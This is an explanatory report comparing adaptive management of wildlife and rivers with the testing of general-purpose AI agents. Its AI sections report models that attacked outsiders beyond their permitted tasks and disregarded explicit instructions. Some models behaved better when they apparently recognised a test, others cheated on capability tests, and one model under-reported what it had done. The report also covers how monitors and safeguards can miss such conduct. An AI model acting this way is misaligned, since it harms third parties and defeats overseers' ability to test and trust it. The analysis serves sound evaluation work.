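COTSbot, an underwater robot from Queensland University of Technology, injects and kills crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral on the Great Barrier Reef. The starfish is native there, but its numbers periodically rise sharply. According to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*, the robot first sent video to a boat, where researchers checked each starfish it had identified and approved the injection. Later they only monitored it while it worked alone. Ticha (2016) reported in *New killer robot set to destroy pests on the Great Barrier Reef* that it had completed its reef trials by October 2016.

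People chose the reef and the target species, and on its autonomous runs COTSbot set its own path, classified objects as starfish, and injected them. QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* reports a detection accuracy of 99.4%, but the share of injections that hit starfish depends on how rare starfish are on the reef. If the robot examines 10,000 objects, 100 of them starfish, and misclassifies 0.6% of each kind, it will inject about 99 starfish and 59 other things. Neither QUT nor Cosmos reports how many starfish the robot killed in the trials or whether the population fell.

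Divers still cull the starfish in the official programme. The Reef Authority's *Crown of thorns starfish control program* reports that they killed 64,879 starfish in 2025–26, in 17,528 hours under water. They follow a simple written rule for when they can stop. Where coral covers more than 40% of the reef, they keep returning until they find fewer than 0.08 starfish per minute of searching, and where it covers less, the threshold is 0.04. This rule controls the population, and a robot that replaced the divers could follow it unchanged.

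In Norway, automatic gates sort salmon as they swim upriver. Pink salmon are invasive there, and they die in large numbers after spawning, which pollutes the rivers. Simula's *AI-powered Fish Trap to Protect Norwegian Rivers* describes a prototype installed in the Storelva river in 2022. A camera system identifies each fish, and the gate lets native species through and diverts pink salmon. FISHBIO, an American company, brought a similar system to the Repparfjord River in June 2025. The software sorts the fish, but people decided in advance to remove every pink salmon, and the software doesn't adjust that rule to how the pink salmon or native populations respond.

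Huawei, one of Simula's partners, reports more than 99% accuracy in recognising fish. It also reports that some wild Atlantic salmon wait below the gate, potentially for days, until the pink salmon have gone through. A test that counts only correctly identified fish would miss this delay, because salmon waiting downstream have not reached the camera.

In *Controlling Fish Schools via Reinforcement Learning of Virtual Fish Movement* (2026), a policy trained with reinforcement learning moved virtual fish to guide a real school towards the edges of a laboratory tank. Researchers can see the result of such a policy within a single experiment and try again with the same fish, which a manager of wild walleye cannot do.

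## Duck hunting in the United States: learning while managing

The calculation that sets American duck seasons changes a little every year, while the tuna rule, which scientists tested on many models before anyone used it, stays fixed for years. Since 1995, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has compared its models of the mallard population with each spring's count and adjusted the models to match. People wrote the models and the arithmetic, so the system involves no machine learning, but it has three decades of published records.

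### Decisions as experiments

The programme is based on adaptive management, an idea developed by the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters, who worked together in Canada in the 1970s. Holling edited *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and Walters developed the mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). They argued that managers could not learn enough about a fishery or forest by studying it before they acted, so they should learn from the results of their actions. Managers write down competing models, make a decision, monitor the result, and give more weight to the models that predicted it.

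In passive learning, managers choose whatever looks best on current evidence and learn from the results. In active learning, they choose partly to gain information, and accept worse short-term results to get it. Trying an untested action in reinforcement learning involves the same trade-off.

Experimenting is worthwhile only if it gives an answer quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the present hunting season gives a harvest worth 100 a year. There is an even chance that a different season would eventually give 110, and otherwise the present one is best. Finding out takes one or more trial seasons, each with a harvest worth 80. Over ten years, never experimenting gives 1,000. If one trial season settles the matter, the average total is 80 + 9 × 105 = 1,025. With two trial seasons it is 1,000, the same as never experimenting, and with four it is 950.

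### From the spring count to the hunting season

Each spring, air crews count ducks and ponds across the northern breeding grounds. Staff also put leg bands on ducks before the hunting season, and the bands that hunters report show what share of the birds they shoot. The Service then chooses among a few packages of rules. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) lists these for the Mississippi Flyway, one of four regions that follow the ducks' migration routes:

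| Season | Days | Ducks per hunter per day (mallards) | Expected share of adult male mallards shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0.9%, mostly in Canada |
| Restrictive | 30 | 3 (2) | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 | 6 (4) | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 | 6 (4) | 11.1% |

Managers set the season for both the Mississippi and Central flyways based on the mallards that breed in the middle of the continent. They use dynamic programming to compute a table of the hunting rules that give the largest total harvest over the long run, for every combination of mallard numbers, pond numbers and the previous year's rules. For 2025, if the previous season was liberal and there were 5 million ponds, the table prescribed a closed season at 4 million mallards or fewer, a restrictive one from 4.25 to 4.75 million, a moderate one at 5 million, and a liberal one from 5.25 million up. The 2024 count was 6.61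 million mallards, so the 2025 season was liberal.

Each autumn, managers decide on the following year's duck harvest, so the season that opened in autumn 2025 depended on birds counted in spring 2024. In August 2026, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service replaced the yearly rulemaking with memoranda but kept the yearly decision on harvest (*Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons*, 2026).

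Some of the table came from negotiation. In 2003 the flyway councils, which represent the states, asked the Service not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. When the Service removed Alaskan birds from the count in 2008, it first lowered this threshold to 5.25 million. Simulations suggested that closures would become 70% more frequent with this threshold, so the Service chose 4.75 million, which kept the expected results about the same.

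### Four models and their weights

The original programme used four models, which combined competing answers to two questions that biologists disagreed about. The first was whether hunting deaths are additive or compensatory. If they are additive, they come on top of natural deaths, so each duck shot leaves one fewer the next spring. If they are compensatory, fewer ducks die of other causes after the season, so moderate hunting makes little difference to the spring population. The second question was how sharply breeding success falls as mallards become more crowded, an effect called density dependence.

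Each model had a weight, the probability that it was the best of the four, and the weights influenced which season came out as optimal. After each count, Bayes' rule updated them:

new weight of model i = wᵢLᵢ / Σ wⱼLⱼ,

where w is the old weight and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the count was under that model. If prediction errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, L is proportional to exp[−(count − prediction)² / 2σ²].

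Suppose two models have equal weights and predict 8.0 and 7.0 million birds, with σ = 0.5 million. The crews count 7.2 million. The likelihoods are proportional to exp(−1.28) = 0.28 and exp(−0.08) = 0.92, so the weight of the second model rises from 0.5 to 0.92 / (0.28 + 0.92), or about 0.77.

The actual weights moved far more slowly. The four models started equal in 1995. Later figures come from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2007) and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's report for the 2022 season:

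| Year of weights | Hunting deaths additive | Density dependence weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
| 2005 | 58% | 91% |
| 2007 | 60% | 90% |
| 2019 | 72% | over 99% |

These are the last weights for mid-continent mallards. The pandemic prevented the main counts in 2020 and 2021, so the Service used predicted populations to set seasons. In 2022 it replaced the four models with one.

The programme taught managers a good deal about breeding but fairly little about hunting, which is the part they control. The evidence for additive deaths changed less in 24 years than it did after a single count in the invented example. Even the 99% is only a comparison between models. The Service cautions that a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with its biological hypothesis.

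### When every model is wrong

The weights always add up to 100%, so when one model's weight falls, another's must rise, even if all the models predict badly. Suppose the crews in the example count 5.0 million birds instead of 7.2 million. The second model's prediction is too high by four standard deviations, an error that should happen about once in 16,000 counts if the model were correct. Its weight still rises to 99.995% because the first model's prediction is even worse. A manager who looked only at the weights would be almost certain that the second model was right, despite its large error.

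Something like this happened in 1999, when the count was well above all four predictions. The Service suggested that all four models might be missing an important factor. It could see the problem because it also plotted predictions against counts, a check that the weights cannot replace.

Runge, Johnson and colleagues later made a larger revision in *A Revised Protocol for the Adaptive Harvest Management of Mid-continent Mallards* (2002). They put the survival and breeding rates measured from 1961 to 1995 into the equation that all the models shared, and the equation predicted 10.8% too many mallards on average. They could not tell which measurements were at fault, because multiplying all the survival rates by 0.90 would remove the bias, and so would multiplying the breeding rates by 0.74. Oreskes and colleagues described the same kind of ambiguity in groundwater models.

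They also found that the programme had understated its prediction errors, which made the weights change too fast. In the example, doubling σ to 1 million lowers the second model's new weight from 0.77 to 0.57. After Runge and colleagues corrected both faults, the evidence for additive hunting deaths and strong density dependence became much weaker. This is probably because these hypotheses tend to predict fewer birds, so when every model predicts too many, they gain weight whether or not their biology is right.

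The single model introduced in 2022 estimates the effect of hunting, which can lie anywhere between fully compensatory and fully additive. It combines the counts with data from leg bands and the ages of shot birds. The 2024 estimates imply that a liberal season lowers an adult male's chance of surviving the year from about 76% to 69%, while fully additive hunting would lower it to 66%. For adult females, it falls from 62% to 60%, compared with 57.5% if hunting were fully additive. Hunting deaths therefore appear to be partly additive, which neither of the original hypotheses allowed.

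The new model's structure can still be wrong. For example, it relates breeding to the number of ponds and mallards but has no term for pond quality. Re-estimating the model's parameters each year lets them follow a changing environment, but it could also hide a missing process, as it may have done in the greenhouse twin.

### Nearly three decades of liberal seasons

The additive and compensatory hypotheses predict different results when hunting changes, but hunting has hardly changed. Every season since the late 1990s has been liberal, so the Service has direct estimates of harvest rates under the current rules only for liberal seasons. The moderate and restrictive figures in the table of packages are predictions scaled from older data.

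The data do include shorter seasons from 1988 to 1993, but ducks were scarce and the prairies were dry in those years. Drought can therefore confound a comparison with later liberal seasons, just as severity of illness can confound comparisons of treatments in hospital records.

A deliberate experiment would be slow. A restrictive season should leave about 8% more adult males alive than a liberal one if hunting deaths are fully additive, and no more if they are fully compensatory. But the mallard count varies by about 10% around the model's prediction because of unexplained population changes and counting errors. If the whole population responded as adult males do, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 25 restrictive and 25 liberal seasons, according to the formula used earlier for wheat plots. Moderate and liberal seasons would differ by only about 2.5%, so the same test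 would take roughly 500 years. Leg bands would shorten these times because they measure survival directly.

There is thus a reasonable case for passive learning. In *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests* (2002), Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky compared it with the best possible active strategy in simulation, and found that it should perform nearly as well given the models, objectives and packages available. But the simulation used the four models to represent the duck population, so if all four understated the effect of hunting, they also understated what an experiment could reveal.

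In 2002 the Service let liberal and moderate seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. It had predicted that this would raise the harvest rate of mid-continent mallards by 15%, but the estimate is now about 4%, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The Service warns that a reliable estimate would need control areas and random assignment.

The programme now comes closest to active learning with another species, the northern pintail. For the 2022 season, the old pintail models supported a limit of one bird per hunter per day, with a predicted population of 2.5 million. For 2025, a new model and new objectives supported three per day, although crews had counted only 1.97 million birds. The change of model therefore mattered more than the change in the number of birds. The Service calls the new limit experimental and plans to evaluate it after three seasons and up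 to two years of analysis. All four flyways raised their limits together, so if pintails decline, there will be no group under the old limit for comparison.

### The 2026 count and the argument over hunting

Crews counted 5.9 million mallards in spring 2026, 11% fewer than in 2025 and 26% below the long-term average (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer, 2026, *Waterfowl Population Status, 2026*). This was the lowest count since 1993, according to *Waterfowl Season Outlook* (Murphey, 2026), written for the conservation group Ducks Unlimited. The number of ponds had increased by 14% in a year to 4.8 million but was still 9% below average.

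Most waterfowl biologists blame habitat for the decline. In an interview for *Mallard Numbers Continue to Decline, According to Latest USFWS Survey* (Krebs, 2026), Todd Arnold of the hunters' group Delta Waterfowl linked it to years of dry prairies. Hunters who want to spare hens disagree, and *For Every Hen You Kill, Buy an Extra Duck Stamp* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the argument has intensified online. *Why no ducks?*, a Louisiana newspaper column by Flores, presents the views of Paul Yakupzack, a retired federal biologist who agrees that habitat loss is probably the main historical cause but thinks that liberal seasons based on faulty surveys are making the decline worse.

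The counts partly support the biologists. Mid-continent mallards increased from 7.4 million in 2006 to 11.9 million in 2016, then fell to 6.2 million in 2023, and the season was liberal throughout. Hunting rules that did not change cannot easily explain both the rise and the fall, but the counts don't show whether a shorter season would help now.

A common statistic has the same limitation. Mississippi State University Extension attributes less than 10% of mallard population growth to survival outside the breeding season, which includes the effect of hunting. If this figure is the share of past variation in growth that survival explains, it could be small because survival barely varied, even if changing survival would have a large effect.

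Yakupzack's main criticism of the data is that the survey assumes equal numbers of males and females, when the true ratio is closer to 80 to 20. The sex ratio is a weak point, because no programme measured it and Runge and colleagues had to calculate their figure of 52% males. But 80% is hard to reconcile with their other data. In their equation, 80% males with average survival and breeding rates would make the population shrink by 13% a year, and mallards would have almost vanished between 1961 and 1995. About 65% males would have removed the 10.8% bias, if all the other rates were right. A constant error in the ratio also would not explain why the count has halved since 2016.

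The other criticism is that crews still count ponds that farmers have drained into bare wet patches, where ducks cannot nest. A model that omits this change would become less accurate over time, because the same number of ponds would produce fewer ducklings each decade. The Service could test for this by checking whether a model fitted to older data predicts too many young birds in recent years.

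Murphey reports that the Service is expected to recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28. A speaker quoted in *Another liberal duck season for 2027?* (Drieslein, 2026) puts a moderate season "a couple of steps away". This is consistent with the 2025 table, which prescribes a moderate season at 5.25 million mallards and 4.75 million ponds, so another 11% fall in mallards would be roughly enough to trigger one. It would be the programme's first moderate season under the current rules, but it would come when mallard numbers were low and probably during a drought. If mallards then recovered, rain and the moderate season would both be plausible causes.

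### How often the cycle is completed

The duck programme is unusual because it has repeated the whole cycle for decades. Walters reviewed 25 attempts at adaptive management of rivers and coasts in *Challenges in Adaptive Management of Riparian and Coastal Ecosystems* (1997). Only seven had led to large management experiments, and only two of those had a sound statistical design. Many of the others never got beyond building and refining models.

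Ten years later, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters reviewed more than 100 cases and judged most of them failures because no experiment took place. Walters blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of running such a programme. The earlier review also described officials who protected existing arrangements, and experiments that seemed too expensive or too risky for the species concerned.

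Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) searched the literature more systematically in *Adaptive management of biological systems*. Of 1,336 articles, 61 explicitly claimed to carry out adaptive management. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. A project without published data may still have helped its managers, so 13 is probably too low a count of successes. But nobody else can check what its managers learned.

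Defenders reply that many of these failures come from applying the method, or just its name, where it doesn't fit. In *An Introduction to Adaptive Management for Threatened and Endangered Species* (2011), Runge, who had led the mallard revision, attributes the shortage of examples partly to confusion over the term, institutional inertia and mistaken ideas about where the approach fits. The method suits recurring decisions, such as setting each year's duck season, where managers could learn something in time to change a later choice, rather than one-time decisions such as whether to build a dam. Westgate and colleagues also found that a small but growing number of projects had applied the method effectively to complex problems.

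This reply is persuasive about poorly chosen projects, but it is less helpful for managers who have a suitable problem and cannot get permission to experiment, the difficulty Walters described most often.

### Floods from Glen Canyon Dam

Managers on the Colorado River in Arizona did get permission. Glen Canyon Dam has held back most of the river's sand since 1963, and the sandbars downstream in the Grand Canyon have eroded. Scientists believed that sand from the remaining tributaries built up on the riverbed over several years, and that a flood could lift it onto the banks. In spring 1996, the dam released about 1,270 cubic metres of water a second for seven days. This was more than the turbines could use, so the experiment meant losing some electricity as well as spending research money.

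The sandbars grew within days, as predicted, but the explanation was wrong. Much of the new sand had come from the lower parts of existing sandbars, and the new deposits soon began to wash away. Later measurements showed that ordinary dam releases carry most tributary sand downstream within months, so little had accumulated on the riverbed. A manager who had monitored only the sandbars' height in the first week would have called the flood a success and repeated it on the same schedule.

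The managers changed the timing instead. In November 2004 they released a 60-hour flood soon after a tributary, the Paria River, had delivered fresh sand. The flood built larger bars than the 1996 flood had in the stretch where that sand was plentiful, but had less effect further downstream. After another test in 2008, the government adopted a standing plan in 2012 that ties floods to the supply of sand. Floods followed in several years up to 2023. Many bars usually grow after a flood and then erode over the following months, so managers have to keep repeating the floods to maintain them.

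The 2008 flood also unintentionally helped more young rainbow trout survive below the dam. Trout are not native to the river, and they eat and compete with the humpback chub, a protected native fish.

Crews had already tried removing trout directly. From 2003 to 2006 they took thousands out of one stretch of the river, and the chub increased. But trout also declined in a comparison stretch where none were removed, and drought had lowered the reservoir, which made the released water warmer and better for chub. In *Nonnative Fish Control in the Colorado River in Grand Canyon, Arizona*, Coggins, Yard and Pine (2011) could not separate the effect of the removal from these other changes. Without the comparison stretch, the managers could easily have credited the whole decline in trout to the removal.

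Melis, Walters and Korman (2015), in *Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon*, concluded that none of the programme's large experiments had yet shown unambiguously how to run the dam. They still counted the programme as a scientific success, because most of its lessons came from results the models had failed to predict.

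## What carries over to testing general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT can write software, discuss a diagnosis or water a tomato plant. People increasingly run them as agents, which use software tools to take many steps without waiting for instructions. An agent is a controller in this report's sense because it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. It interacts with websites, programs and people, which form an open system that no test environment reproduces.

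The insulin and tuna controllers relied on a stated context of use, tests on many simulated patients or fish stocks, gradually wider use, checks that conditions stayed within the tested range, and a fallback. AI developers and the organisations that test their models now use some version of each. The range check carries over least well to general-purpose AI, because hardly anyone has defined the tested range.

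### Arguing that one use is safe

The safety case is the counterpart of the context of use. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models, announced work on safety cases in 2024. It uses the term to mean an organised argument that training or using an AI system is safe in one specified setting. For instance, a company might argue that a coding agent is safe for its internal software because the agent can only propose changes and an engineer reads each one. If the company later lets the agent install changes itself, it has to argue the case again.

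Safety cases suit a narrow product better than a general chatbot. The FDA could limit its question to a single meal in people with type 1 diabetes, but a chatbot's developer doesn't choose what users will ask. Developers can instead argue that a model is incapable of some harm, whoever uses it. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system has no capability for cyberattacks. But the institute has found that measured capability changes when testers raise the usual cap on computing power, so a model that seems incapable under the cap may be capable when a customer pays for more computing power.

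What testers tell a model about its environment also has to be true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

### Scenarios written by a language model

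In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise in which some AI agents took unauthorised actions against people and organisations that had nothing to do with it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they were capable of. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported that no harm resulted.

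*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether this was an isolated event. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether it tried to attack an outsider instead. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer.

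Varied scenarios are the counterpart of the tuna scientists' operating models, but they are built differently. CCSBT's scientists fit every operating model to the real history of the stock. An automated pipeline wrote the AI scenarios, and one language model, Claude Opus 5, simulated all of them. Anything Opus 5 tends to leave out may be missing from all 100, just as weeds are missing from many crop models. Every scenario also starts after failed attempts, when an unauthorised shortcut is most useful. The scenarios therefore resemble the harsher robustness tests for tuna, and the 60% does not estimate how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in ordinary use.

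Scenarios closer to ordinary use would help keep models from recognizing tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built varied scenarios that the tested models could not reliably tell from real deployment. An earlier round of this work found no research sabotage by three Anthropic models. UK AISI cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was likely to succeed, which the method might not catch.

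Researchers can rerun software from an earlier point, but they cannot return the tuna stock to 2011 and try a different catch limit. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of the worst July run and stopped it just before a harmful step. They added evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulator. They could repeat this from the same point, changing only the evidence.

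Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. When it was given an explicit instruction not to attack as well, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples (95% interval about 3% to 31%). Yet when asked directly, with the same amount of evidence, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this part of the study showed a similar gap between answers and actions, so testers who only asked questions would have had a reassuring result.

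### When the model recognises the test

Unlike tuna in an assessment year, an AI model may behave differently in a test. The newer Claude models attacked much less often in the simulated scenarios (1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5). The possibility that the task was an alignment test, a test of whether a model acts as intended, also came up far more often in their written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

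A simple model shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in a share s of test runs and a share u of real tasks, then

measured rate = p(1 − s), and real rate = p(1 − u).

With p = 10%, s = 90% and u = 5%, misbehaviour appears in 1% of test runs, while the real rate is 9.5%. More runs would only measure the 1% more precisely. More records could not correct the over-optimistic scores in sepsis research either, because the database would still leave out the same information.

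Evaluators could count only the runs in which the model didn't mention a test. In this example, that would leave 100 of the 1,000 runs, and those 100 might come disproportionately from certain kinds of scenario. The written reasoning also doesn't always show whether the model suspects a test. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

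Recognising a simulation can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that treats its targets as simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high and the newer Claude models' scores too low. But evaluators can't dismiss such attacks as harmless play-acting, because in July Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation, which would make failing such a test more informative than passing it.

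Hiding a test from the AI being tested is difficult. In one AISI experiment, an open-source agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had taken precautions against this.

### One fault in every copy

A popular model may run as millions of copies, all with the same faults. Suppose a company uses 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day. If they share a fault that some rare event triggers, all 1,000 fail together, on average once in almost three years. The average number of failures is the same, but staff who can handle one a day could not handle 1,000 at once. A 60-day trial would have a 94% chance of missing the shared fault.

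Shared faults also reduce what repeated tests can show. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation ρ, then n runs carry as much information about the average failure rate as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand runs are worth about ten.

Insulin pumps share software, as copies of an AI do, and one error affected 33 people in the Control-IQ trial. But a pump does one job, and its wearers' bodies and habits differ, so a fault is less likely than one in a general-purpose AI to harm everyone on the same day. One repair can also fix every copy of an AI, whereas a vet or farm manager would have to treat animals or fields one at a time.

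Using one AI model to monitor another can reintroduce the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in one of Anthropic's own incidents, a monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The almond irrigation controller had a similar weakness because its safety check relied on the same model used to train it.

### Gates before release

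AI developers also roll out models in stages, testing a model internally, then giving it to a few users, then releasing it widely. OpenAI stopped a model at the first of these stages in September 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than the company's earlier models, but that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

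The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer will hold back a more capable model when its tests go badly. Comparing the model with its predecessor was also sensible, for the same reason that the hotel trial of an insulin controller needed a comparison with ordinary treatment. But the decision shows little about how accurate the tests were, because nobody will find out how the model would have behaved in use. If tests wrongly pass a model, the error becomes apparent only after its release.

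Some people want the law to require such gates. In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a safety review like the FDA's to the US Senate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines a law with some of the same elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. The law would also slow frontier development and limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily started with a 14-day wait, as an experiment.

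In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait far too short. Häggström supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of 90 days would add almost a year and a half. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because AI has great benefits.

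They disagree mainly about how long to wait, but what happens during the wait matters as much. Anthropic's pledge, as worded, sets a waiting period but names no result that would extend it. The insulin developers had to show that a controller worked in hotels before people used it at home for months. A 14-day wait could work the same way if the company stated in advance which tests it would run and what would count as failure. It would still miss any harm that takes longer than two weeks to appear.

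### Checking use against the tests

CCSBT's scientists predict a range for each year's tuna data, and a value outside it can count as an exceptional circumstance. An AI developer could similarly predict before release, for example, that an agent will ask permission before 95–98% of purchases, and then investigate if the real figure is 80%. The AISI scenarios came with no such forecast for ordinary use, so there is no predicted range to compare with the agent's actual behaviour.

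Developers search their records for incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of records that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but one Claude model may overlook what another does.

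Outside evaluators can check whether a company is testing for the right problems. Anthropic has begun giving evaluators access similar to what its own employees have. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These groups can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

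An early result shows both the value and the limits of this access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It freely stated its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Because of those redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement, whereas the Australian and Japanese papers on tuna let outsiders see why two groups of scientists interpreted the same index differently.

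There is little public evidence on how well pre-release tests predict behaviour in use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives one comparison, though it concerns quality rather than safety. Human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a benchmark that checks software repairs automatically. They objected to the code's quality and to breaches of their projects' conventions. Like the profit formula for dwarf tomatoes, the score left out things that users cared about. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so some scores may overstate what a model can do without cheating.

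AI testing lacks an equivalent of Visentin's comparison for insulin, which put simulated and real low-glucose events side by side. A developer could produce one by publishing, for each released model, the failure rate predicted from its tests and the rate in a random sample of real tasks. The sample would have to be large. If one task in 10,000 goes badly wrong, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such failure.

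### Fallbacks that don't depend on the model

When Control-IQ loses its sensor, the pump returns to preset doses. An AI agent could similarly fall back to an older model, a version without internet access, or a person. UK AISI now puts more emphasis on containment. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Containment suits this problem because a network that blocks outside connections works without anyone having to predict what the agent will try.

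AISI's discovery of the July incident also supports simple, independent checks. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it within hours, far faster than managers can rebuild a fish stock. But withdrawal doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending messages or deleting files. It also doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. Users also need a workable fallback. Patients had years of experience with preset insulin doses, but a company that has handed a job to an agent may no longer employ people who can do it. An older model is easier to keep ready, but it may have the same fault. Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model, attacked outsiders in 8% of the AISI runs.

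### A year-long trial of a model that lasts months

METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. During a trial lasting t months, the horizon of the best models therefore grows by a factor of

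2^(t/3.6).

| Length of test | Example | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | Anthropic's waiting period | 9% |
| 90 days | Upper end of Amodei's proposed legal wait | 1.8 times |
| 26 weeks | Home trial of Control-IQ | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | One full cycle of seasons | 10 times |
| 3 years | English wheat trial | about 1,000 times |

If the best models can do 27-hour tasks when a one-year trial starts, the best models at its end could do tasks of about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. The last row assumes the trend will hold for three years, and nobody knows whether it will.

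The tenfold figure is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% error in the doubling time would put one-year growth between about 8 and 13 times. The horizons were less certain and could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

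A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Task difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily each time task length doubles. Today's best models are already well past 30 minutes, so another tenfold increase would probably be a substantial gain.

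A completed trial would still be valid for the model it tested, used in the same way, but most users would want a newer model. Some of the old evidence would carry over, but a good result can depend on what a model was unable to do. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack on an outsider in the AISI scenarios, mostly because of practical obstacles, according to its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, later and more capable OpenAI models, attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, respectively. Anyone who had taken GPT-5.5's record as evidence of restraint would have underestimated how often its successors would attack.

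Running many copies of an AI at once can shorten part of a trial. Ten thousand copies complete a combined year of operation in less than an hour, enough to find faults that appear within a single task. But such a short trial can't show whether people gradually stop checking an agent's work, or how criminals adapt to a new model over several months. Wheat trials have the same limit, because adding plots can't replace adding seasons.

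### Approving the process instead

Under a predetermined change control plan, a regulator approves the tests for future updates in advance, so each model would not need a new trial. A plan for an AI agent might require each version to be at least as honest as the last about its own actions and no more likely to exceed its permissions. GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed both requirements. Such a plan would suit small updates to a product with a stated use, such as a coding agent that can only propose changes.

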